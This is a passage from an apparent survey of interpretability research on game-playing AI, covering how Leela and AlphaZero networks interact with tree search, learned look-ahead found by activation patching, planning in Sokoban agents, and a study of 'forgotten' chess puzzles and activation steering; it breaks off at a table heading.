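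In the position the researchers study most closely, White can give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen. The policy gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. The researchers attribute this error to features that give too much weight to a defensive role of one of White's pawns. This is a plausible account of why the network alone gets the move wrong, but it doesn't cover the full program, which would almost certainly give checkmate. With a prior of 28.8%, the search should try the queen move early, use the rules to score it as a certain win, and keep returning to it.

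Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, point out that earlier work on AlphaZero's concepts ignored search and sequences of moves. They argue that general principles don't settle the move in some endgames and attacking positions, so the player has to calculate. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, goes further and argues that methods based on a single hidden state cannot interpret multi-step planning at all. This claim is probably too strong, since *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that Leela's network represents future moves within a single forward pass.

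### The search is already open to inspection

One objection is that the search needs no interpreting. Its code is public, it follows a short formula, and a program can save the whole tree, so anyone can look up the numbers to see why a move got the most visits.

The search tree is in some respects easier to interpret than the network, because a visit count has a known meaning, while researchers have to guess what an activation means. A saved tree shows exactly which moves the search tried, when the leading move changed and which reply lowered a move's average value. A researcher can change one value in the tree, rerun the search and see whether the program still plays the same move.

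The search tree is large, though. A search with 800 simulations creates up to 800 positions. With about 30 legal moves in each, the tree holds a prior, a visit count and an average value for some 24,000 moves, most of them unvisited. Strong engines run searches with millions of simulations, which produce far more data than a person could read. Any summary has to leave most of this out, and it can mislead even if every number in it is right. For instance, the principal variation shows the line of play the search favored but not why it rejected the alternatives.

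An explanation based on the tree also ends in a judgment that the tree can't explain, unless the line reaches checkmate or a draw by rule. Schut and colleagues print some of AlphaZero's calculations in the style of a chess book. In one, White first retreats the queen, and the main line runs for 15 moves and ends with the verdict that White is better. A strong player can follow each move and still want to know why White is better at the end. Explaining that requires understanding how the network evaluates the final position and others like it.

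The objection therefore refutes the claim that the search is a black box, but the search still matters to an explanation. The tree shows which positions had evaluations that mattered, so an analysis of the network can start from those positions instead of from the root. McGrath and colleagues mention a related possibility for future work. The commercial program DecodeChess describes a concept as relevant only if an engine's search tree shows that it affects the game.

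### A policy trained to imitate the search

A more serious objection is that the policy is trained to predict the search's visit counts. If it learned to do this perfectly, a single forward pass would already give the search's result, and interpreting the network would be enough to explain the move.

This idea makes testable predictions. The policy's first choice should nearly always match the move the program plays after searching, and the gap in strength between the network alone and the full program should shrink toward zero as training goes on. Where the policy's first choice is still wrong, a probe should be able to recover the better move from the network's activations at the root position.

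The gap in strength between playing with search and playing by the policy alone is large, more than 2,000 Elo points for AlphaGo Zero, and it seems to last throughout training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a MuZero network on Ms. Pacman with 50 simulations per decision and tested it both ways at many points in training. It always played better with search. In the same test on Go, with a network trained at 800 simulations, longer searches improved play much more than in Ms. Pacman.

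The gap between the policy and the search persists partly because the policy is trained to match the search, which improves as the policy does. The policy would catch up only if searching no longer changed its choices. The network also has a fixed number of layers, whereas a search can run more simulations on harder positions.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that even a perfect copy of the visit counts might not be the best policy for playing without search. Their argument concerns a strong Leela network, the same one that *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines. They call visit counts a noisy stand-in for the move most likely to win in play without search. They also note that the training games came from the full program, which reaches different positions than the policy does alone.

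Their measurements give the objection some support. Without any search, the network solves 93.9% of 100,000 chess puzzles. In 71% of its failures, the correct move is its second choice. So the network usually has the right move among its main candidates but lacks the comparison that would put that move first. A search can supply this comparison quickly if the move already has a substantial prior probability.

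Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by letting it play against itself without search. About 2,000 training steps raised its puzzle accuracy to 94.9% and its accuracy on checkmates in four from 77% to 81%. The extra training recovered no solution to which the original policy had given a probability below about 5%. This suggests that the network already represented the solution to some of the puzzles it failed but not to others, though a low output probability does not prove that the solution is absent from the activations.

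Puzzles are also a lenient test, because each has a clear solution. In one of the experiments, training on puzzles alone produced the largest gains in puzzle accuracy but lowered the network's rating in games by about 260 Elo points. Even playing strength without search is hard to measure, because ratings depend so much on the opponents. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for this reason, citing the network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which was rated 2,895 against people in online blitz but 2,299 in a tournament among engines.

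Training the network to imitate the search therefore gives it much, but not all, of the search's result. For a given move, the simplest check is to compare the policy's first choice with the most visited move. If they agree, the network may contain the reason for the move, although the search could have reached it for a different reason. If they disagree, an analysis of the network at the root position explains a move that the program rejected.

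### When search and network acquire a concept in Hex

If the policy learns from the search, the full program should be able to use an idea before the network has learned it. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested this in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Hex has no captures or draws, and the first player wins under perfect play.

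Lovering and colleagues examined 21 training checkpoints of a program that used AlphaZero's method to play Hex on a 9×9 board. Its network had eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search covered 64 positions. Playing first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

The nine concepts come from guides for human players, and each is a pattern of cells. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same color share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other to keep the pieces connected. Seven of the concepts help a player connect or block. The other two describe cells not worth filling, such as dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them.

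Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards for each concept, including counterexamples that had the same number of pieces but scattered the ones that would form the pattern. They trained a linear probe on each layer to distinguish boards with the pattern from counterexamples. As a control, they rearranged the cells by a fixed random rule and trained the probes again. The shuffled boards hold the same information but no longer make sense as Hex positions, so any extra accuracy on the real boards reflects something the network has learned about the game. Most concepts passed this check, but the probes detected the two concepts about ladders, which are forced sequences along an edge, almost as easily on shuffled boards.

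The probes detected a pattern best in the final layers when it was already connected to both sides of the board, so that using it would win the game, and best in the middle layers when the same pattern stood alone. Lovering and colleagues suggest that patterns which decide the next move may be represented closer to the output, but they did not test this.

To find out whether the program also uses a concept, the researchers built 100 test boards for each concept. In the tests of helpful patterns, the opponent attacks the pattern, and the program wins if it replies correctly and otherwise loses. They ran these tests on the policy alone and on the search. In the tests of useless cells, the program had to finish a game against itself without filling them.

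The tests had to force the program to win quickly because its training rewards a win equally however long it takes. In one position where Black had several ways to win, nearly all the moves had values above 0.98, and the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. The tree suggests that this happened because the values were too similar to separate the moves, which is a simpler explanation than the network failing to recognize the quickest win.

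By the end of training, both the policy and the search could use all seven helpful patterns. The program still filled useless cells in about a quarter of the relevant tests, probably because this rarely makes it lose the game.

The search began to pass the tests earlier in training than the policy did, with the main improvement about halfway through. Lovering and colleagues also compared the first checkpoints at which behavior and probe results had improved by 5% over their starting levels. Behavior generally improved first, and both leveled off near the end of training. The researchers conclude that the search finds a concept first and the network then learns it by training to match the search. The network could instead have learned the patterns first, from game results through its value output, and passed them on to the search.

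The result fits the way AlphaZero trains, but the comparison is not entirely even. The test boards are close to the end of the game, so some simulations can reach a finished position, where the rules determine the winner. The search can therefore pass even if nothing in the network corresponds to a bridge. The probes and the behavioral tests also use different boards and scales, so a 5% improvement on one is not equivalent to 5% on the other. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that all the tests of helpful patterns could be measuring only whether the program stops an opponent who is about to win. They did not change any activations, so they cannot say whether the program uses what the probes found.

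For part of training, then, the full program could handle patterns that its policy still got wrong, so a study of the network alone would have underestimated the program. The two later agreed, which supports the imitation objection, at least for patterns like these. They involve only a few cells and come up constantly in Hex, so self-play provides many examples to learn from. A policy has far fewer chances to learn a winning idea that depends on the exact placement of every piece.

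## Look-ahead inside the network itself

Look-ahead inside a network means that, within one forward pass, the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. A network that gives a winning sacrifice a high probability may be doing this, or it may only have learned what such sacrifices tend to look like. McGrath and colleagues inferred one move of look-ahead in AlphaZero from probes alone, so their result does not show whether the network's choice depended on it.

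In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested Leela with a probe and by changing its activations. They switched off the search so that any planning they found had to happen in the network. They also fine-tuned the network to work without the earlier positions it normally receives alongside the current one, so that they could alter positions freely.

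### Where the network stores a move

Leela's transformer keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Attention heads, 24 in each of the 15 layers, move information between squares. Each head computes a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, which sets how much information moves from one square to the other. The layer then updates each square's list separately.

The weights depend partly on what the two squares contain and partly on a component computed from the whole board. Monroe and colleagues show how the two parts combine for a white rook on c1. The content part favors important pieces, the whole-board part favors squares a rook's move away, and their sum picks out a pinned black knight on c5.

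The policy head scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square where it lands (the target). Any information the network uses to score a move must therefore reach one of those squares by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, so they looked for it there.

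### Choosing puzzles that need calculation

Good players handle many positions without calculating, and the network may do the same, so the researchers looked for positions where look-ahead was likely. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning move and a principal variation, which for this study had to include at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. In their running example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

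A tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters stood in for simple pattern recognition. A puzzle was kept only if the tiny network gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%, while the full network gave each at least 50%. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which kept the line close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles, or one in 40, met these conditions.

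This filter favors sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. The share was 47% before filtering.

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching tests whether part of a network carries information that the output depends on. The researcher runs the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one with a different best move. The researcher then reruns the original position, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position and letting the remaining layers continue from there. If the probability of the original best move drops sharply, the replaced activations carried information that the output depends on. Because the replacement comes from a real position, patching is less likely than other changes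 to put the network into a state it never normally enters, although a mixture of two positions is still unusual.

The alteration has to matter tactically without being obvious. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred versions of each position by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept the versions in which the full network's probability for the right move fell below 10% while the tiny network's assessment of that move hardly worsened. They then picked the one that changed the tiny network's policy least.

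They measured effects as a drop in the log odds of the right move,

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the probability the policy gives it. A drop of 1.88, for example, turns a probability of 50% into 13%.

In the early layers, the altered square had the largest effect, since the two positions differ nowhere else at the start. In the last layers, the target of the first move mattered most, because the policy head reads the move's score there. In the middle layers, the target of the third move became important. In the example, this is h4, which the rook reaches only two moves later. Patching the third move's target in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, while the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than these three averaged only 0.55.

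Jenner and colleagues found no such effect for the opponent's reply. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply through patching doesn't make the player's first move look any worse, so the log odds of the right move need not fall.

### How the third move reaches the first

The patching result alone doesn't rule out that h4 matters because of some feature of the current position, so Jenner and colleagues looked at how information leaves that square.

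They first patched each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. One head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the example, that is from h4 to g6, so the head appears to carry the consequence of a later move back to the move under consideration.

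Ablation tests this more directly. It removes part of a network's computation, usually by setting it to zero, and measures how the output changes. Jenner and colleagues set only that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to turn 50% into 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. It is striking that a single weight can matter this much when the network has about 1.5 million attention weights in each position. In most puzzles the drop was smaller, though, which suggests that the information usually has other routes.

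Another experiment examined what happens after the third move. The researchers identified 78 heads whose weights match the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the network could use the rook heads to work out what it would attack from there. The researchers cut the flow of information out of h4 in the rook heads, but spared the link to the rook's current square so that the network could still represent the move itself. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, such cuts lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or cutting at a random square, had little effect. Features of the present position can't easily explain this, because the links that matter match the moves of a piece that has not yet reached the square.

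Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's target from the activations. It copies the form of an attention weight:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

*h* is a square's activations, *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the targets of the first and third moves, and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned. The probe compares every square *y* with the first move's target, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On puzzles not used in its training, the probe identified the third move's target 92% of the time using the activations after layer 12.

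The same kind of probe reached only 15% accuracy on a copy of the network with random parameters. Guessing among the 64 squares at random would give 1.6%, so some of the answer can be predicted from the board alone. The rest of the accuracy depends on what the network learned in training. The figure applies to forced lines that the network solves, where essentially only one choice of third move is correct.

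The effects are generally weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent replies by moving to a different square from the first move. In these puzzles, zeroing the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 has a larger effect than zeroing the single one. The head's role in look-ahead therefore seems largely tied to sacrifices and recaptures. Sandmann and colleagues found similar but somewhat weaker traces of look-ahead in puzzles that the network gets wrong.

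### Longer lines and different kinds of position

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. In a puzzle labelled 112, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move and the third move lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice above. In a puzzle labelled 123, all three target squares differ.

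Patching the fifth move's target square often lowered the log odds of the right first move, but the effect varied greatly in size between groups. It was strong in group 11223, where the opponent answers each of the player's first two moves by moving to the square it landed on, and the fifth move goes to a new square. It was barely visible in 11233, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The effects for the third move were ordered similarly across groups, which led Cruz to suggest that the network reuses the same mechanism at different distances, though Cruz also lists groups whose results don't fit.

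The seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its target had a small effect in most groups of puzzles, and in the group Cruz examined most closely, a probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz divided about 2,200 puzzles of this length among the groups.

Which heads are involved also depends on the position. L12H12 matters most in group 112 and when the line ends in checkmate. L12H17, in the same layer, carries information back from the third move mainly in longer lines that don't end in checkmate. In groups 122 and 123, no single head stands out. An explanation based on L12H12 would therefore miss much of the network's look-ahead, even among puzzles of the same length.

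Cruz's probes could also decode the opponent's moves, often with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear direct effect. The activations may encode the moves without the policy depending on them, or the policy may use them in a form that patching one square at a time doesn't detect.

If the network worked out each further move in a later layer, longer calculations should rely more on deep layers. One indirect test found no sign of this. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, ablated one by one the 128 attention heads of Maia-3, a network that predicts how people of a chosen rating would play. Raising the rating from 700 to 2,500 shifted influence toward heads in deeper layers, but the shift was no larger for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one. This is weak evidence about Leela, since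 Maia-3 imitates human play and Litman measured the change with rating rather than the depth of the calculation itself.

Cruz acknowledges that none of the tests on Leela can separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned a general procedure for following sequences of moves, or a large stock of patterns that each span several moves. Cruz proposes future tests in positions unlike any in training and under slightly changed rules, where a general procedure should still work.

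### Two candidate lines at once

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several. Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how each line continued. The lines had to be three moves long, not end in checkmate, and use different squares for the player's moves. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

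Patching the target square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. For example, if one line starts with a knight move and the other with a bishop move, patching the target square of the knight line's third move can make the bishop move more likely. Later moves in both lines therefore affect the policy. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with one line, and the groups that Cruz plots contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

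This does not show that the network compares the two lines. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers the knight move's score raises the bishop move's probability. The network could evaluate each line separately, with the comparison happening only when the scores are converted to probabilities.

Results for Leela's larger BT4 network fit this reading. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* took the two most probable moves in many positions and listed the 100 features that most influenced each. On average, only 7% of the features on either list appeared on both, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. When the policy gave one move a clearly higher probability, the overlap was under 2%. In those positions, removing a feature strongly changed later features that supported the same move but hardly affected those that supported the other.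 The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning and connect it to the policy head, which scores each move from its start and destination squares.

A tree search also evaluates lines separately, but it then uses the results to decide which line to examine further. None of these experiments found a step like that in Leela's network.

### Planning in Sokoban without a search procedure

The clearest evidence that a network can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns by trial and error, with no search procedure or built-in model of the game. Its memory is a grid with one cell per board square, and the agent runs its three layers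 three times before every action.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction (if any) from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction (if any) in which it will next push a box off it. Probes trained on a single memory cell did much better than probes trained directly on the board. Across the whole board, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

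The probes' predictions of the routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, even though the agent saw nothing new. In selected examples, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the agent replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. These examples are the study's main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are only descriptive.

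To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory cells along the short route, and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

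| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random patterns almost never produced the desired route there. For the agent's own route, random patterns worked about 30% of the time, and that rate varied widely between sets. The 200 levels of each type were rotated and reflected versions of 25 handmade ones.

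*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar agent on difficult standard levels. The researchers' probe for box movements was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. When they changed the direction the probe predicted for a box, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted the case as a success if any of them worked.

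This agent sometimes walks in circles before making a push. The plan read by the probes changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that the agent has learned to give itself extra computation before an irreversible move.

The researchers distinguish having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans, estimating the outcome of each and selecting the best. They found strong evidence of a plan but no sign that the agent stores a value for each alternative. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search.

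A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the network's weights and found that individual channels of the memory grid, called path channels, represent movement in one direction. A high number in a "right" channel at a square means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. When the researchers stopped 59 path channels from carrying information between steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 remaining channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

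The weights between these channels extend routes a few squares at a time, starting from both the boxes and the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights spread back along the route until it disappears and another can take its place. When two routes lead away from the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. They also found the main components in four other networks they had trained separately.

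The agent therefore chooses between competing plans, which the 2024 study could not establish. It usually picks the shorter route without calculating route lengths, because the shorter route connects box and target sooner and can then suppress the alternatives. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

### What remains for the search

The experiments on Leela trace a move two turns ahead through the activations of a single pass, and change the network's choice by interfering with those activations. This is evidence against Poupart's view that a single hidden state cannot reveal multi-step planning. At least in tactical positions, the network does some calculation of its own rather than supplying only intuition to the search.

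The look-ahead also affects the full program through the priors. In some puzzles, zeroing one weight in L12H12 causes a drop of 1.5 in log odds, which would reduce a prior of 5% to about 1.2%. In the earlier example of a quiet move and a sacrifice, a similar reduction delayed the switch to the sacrifice by more than 300 simulations. Look-ahead can thus save the search hundreds of simulations even when the network alone would still play the wrong move. This is only an estimate, because Jenner and colleagues measured the policy without running the search.

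The network's value output plausibly uses look-ahead too, because Jenner and colleagues found the look-ahead mechanisms in the body that the policy and value heads share, but they didn't test the value output. If it does, each simulation effectively reaches a few moves beyond the end of the tree.

It is unknown how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. The puzzles were among the most favorable positions for finding look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it occurs in every position. Selecting these puzzles also removed much of what makes planning in chess difficult. A sound sacrifice has to work against every defense, but if the opponent has only one reasonable reply, the network can follow a single line without checking whether some other reply refutes it.

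The Sokoban results don't fill this gap. They show that training can produce a planning procedure in a network that runs without a search, but Sokoban has no opponent. The DRC agent can also keep improving its plan from one step to the next, while Leela's network has to finish after 15 layers and starts afresh in each position. The experiments on Leela also left out the search, so they can't show how the engine chooses its final move.

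## Positions where the network is wrong and search is right

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues looked inside Leela's network and ran the engine's search on the same chess puzzles. The experiments on look-ahead switched the search off, and the measurements of playing strength didn't cover the network's internals. The network gets these puzzles wrong even though one of its earlier layers ranks the right move first. With enough simulations, the search almost always plays the right move.

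They used the same network as *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, but without that study's fine-tuning.

### Reading a policy from every layer

The logit lens shows what a network would output if it stopped at a given layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020) for the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 converts its last layer's activations into a probability for each possible next word, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. This can work because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so neighboring layers tend to encode information in the same form. In GPT-2, a reasonable guess often appears by the middle layers, and the later layers refine it.

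Leela needs a modified version. GPT-2's layers leave the running total of activations unscaled, while Leela's layers rescale it after every addition, so the policy head expects activations that have gone through all the rescaling steps. Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the whole network but set everything that the layers after layer *k* would add to zero. This gives a policy for layer *k*:

$$\pi_k = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\text{policy head}(R_{14}(\cdots R_{k+1}(h_k)))\big)$$

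Here *h*ₖ stands for the activations of all 64 squares after layer *k*, and *R* applies only the rescaling step of each later layer. Layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last. The rescaling steps also add learned constants, which the researchers leave out. Keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

The logit lens can mislead because a layer may hold information in a form that the policy head can't read. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it unreliable on some language models and introduced a small trained translator for each layer as an alternative. Sandmann and colleagues avoided trained translators because these learn to reproduce the final output, which would hide the disagreements they wanted to study.

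The policies read from Leela's layers do at least play sensible chess. In a tournament with 400 games per pairing, their Elo rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 993 at layer 5, but gained only about 120 more points by layer 11. The last three layers added more than 1,100 points, bringing the rating to 1,356 at layer 12, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the ranking of moves in Leela's early layers was negatively correlated with its final ranking. The correlation stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply. The last layers can therefore reorder the moves completely rather than steadily refine an early guess, and this usually improves the choice.

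### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move has the highest probability at some earlier layer but not in the output. In their main example, Black can force checkmate by giving up the queen on f1. Without search, the network retreats the queen to c8 instead.

| Policy read from | Queen takes on f1 (right) | Queen to c8 (network's choice) |
|---|---|---|
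| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Other cases are less clear-cut. In one, the probability of a rook sacrifice falls from 88% at layer 10 to 12% in the output, but the two rook moves that overtake it lead to roughly equal positions according to Stockfish. In another, the right move has a probability of 36.0%, just below the 36.1% for the network's top choice.

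To build a large set, the researchers filtered Lichess puzzles much as the earlier look-ahead study had. The tiny comparison network had to give the right first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. The full network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, so that it would find the rest of the line if given the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Similar filters produced 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, for comparison.

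Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning that the player is down material at some point in the line compared with the start. The right first move is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of them.

The definition of a forgotten puzzle is loose, because the right move can rank first at any layer. In the example it ranks first at layer 0, long before the attention heads known to carry look-ahead information. An early layer that favors captures would sometimes rank the right move first without calculating anything. The right move still ranks first at layer 13 in only 43.7% of the set. Its median probability falls from 26.2% at that layer to 15.9% in the output, a much smaller drop than in the example. So the label alone doesn't show that the network worked out the solution and then dropped it.

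### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right first move by a larger amount than 95% of patches on random squares did. By this measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that allowed a clean test.

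Cutting the single look-ahead weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together in 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, the cut lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe could identify the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on a random network were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so part of that difference probably comes from the positions themselves.

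These tests show that look-ahead still affects the right move's probability, but not that it put the move on top. To examine that, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move led at layer 13. When they cut the one weight in L12H12, the move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights instead. When they also cut a similar weight in the head L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a matching control. The right move often led only narrowly, which explains why it sometimes lost its lead even in the controls.

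For a substantial minority of these puzzles, the network relied on look-ahead to find the move that its last layer rejected. The true share may be higher, since the same information can travel by other routes. But the test leaves out more than half of the full set, because in those puzzles the right move had already lost its lead before layer 13.

### A preference for safe moves in the late layers

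If the look-ahead works, something else must push the right move down. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe play, which serves the network well in most games but not in puzzles built around sacrifices. They measured such preferences with the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8. For a concept *c*, such as king safety, they computed how much each legal move changes its value and averaged the changes using a layer's policy:

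$$\Delta c_k = \sum_m \pi_k(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here *s* is the current position and *s*ₘ is the position after move *m*. This measures which moves a layer's policy favors, whereas a probe measures what the layer's activations encode. On 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers tended to favor moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted toward moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

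The researchers then tested whether changing this preference changes the network's choice. They calculated which small change in a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's preference for a concept, and averaged it over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares. The result is a single direction *v*, a list of 768 numbers. Steering adds a multiple of it to every square:

$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot \overline{\lVert h \rVert} \cdot v$$

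The middle factor is the average size of the layer's activations, and α sets the strength and sign. The best setting was α = −0.5 at layer 13 for the opponent's threats, which makes the network give less weight to reducing them.

Without steering, the network solved 88.6% of 10,000 general puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found the whole line or an alternative checkmate. Steering raised the solve rate to 92.4% when the researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other. Steering along random directions helped much less. Over all 10,000 puzzles, the network with the best setting solved 519 that it had missed without steering and missed 129 that it had solved. The same setting also recovered 71.7% of the separate forgotten set, after the researchers removed 53 puzzles that appeared in both sets.

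With steering, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so steering did more than undo forgetting. (These figures imply that about 450 of the network's 1,144 failures were forgotten puzzles.) This suggests that steering also makes the network's play bolder in general, which helps in puzzles.

The direction might also simply promote captures and checks. Concepts that better distinguish these moves from others do tend to steer better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 on two measures of success. But three of the four safety concepts, including the opponent's threats, worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, did only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers.

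Steering at layer 2 worked almost as well as steering at layer 13. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 recovered, the right move's probability changed little through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds occurred in the last layer. Most of the overriding therefore seems to happen in the last layer, even when the intervention comes much earlier. Sandmann and colleagues do not identify the exact computation responsible. "Safety" is their own label for a group of Stockfish terms, which may match the network's internal features only roughly.

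Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks with different widths, depths and training, but causes were tested in only one. Puzzles also don't measure how often the override hurts in ordinary games. The last layer adds about 600 Elo to the network's strength without search, so its effect on move choice must be helpful overall.

### What the search in training would have taught

Leela's policy learns from the search's visit counts, so if the search also rejected these sacrifices, the policy could have learned to avoid them from the search. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training data. Each search ran until further visits barely changed the distribution, which took a median of 861 visits.

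On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. The policy at layer 13 was closer to these visit counts than the final policy was in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 7.3% of the solved puzzles.

Training would therefore have taught the policy the right move if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. The policy had to generalize from other positions, where caution usually works, and it was too cautious in these. This limits the argument that interpreting the policy is enough because it imitates the search. On these puzzles the policy fails to imitate the search, even though the search almost unanimously favors one move.

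The self-play search is especially good at finding unlikely moves because one setting values each untried move at the root as a certain win. In practice, this makes the search try every legal move at least once. The engine does not use this setting in normal play, so a low prior can delay the search from trying a good move.

### Solve rates by search budget

Sandmann and colleagues therefore also ran the engine with its normal settings, using search budgets from 1 to 2,048 simulations. They compared the ordinary network with a version that takes its policy from layer 13 but its value from the full network. The table shows how often the engine played the right first move.

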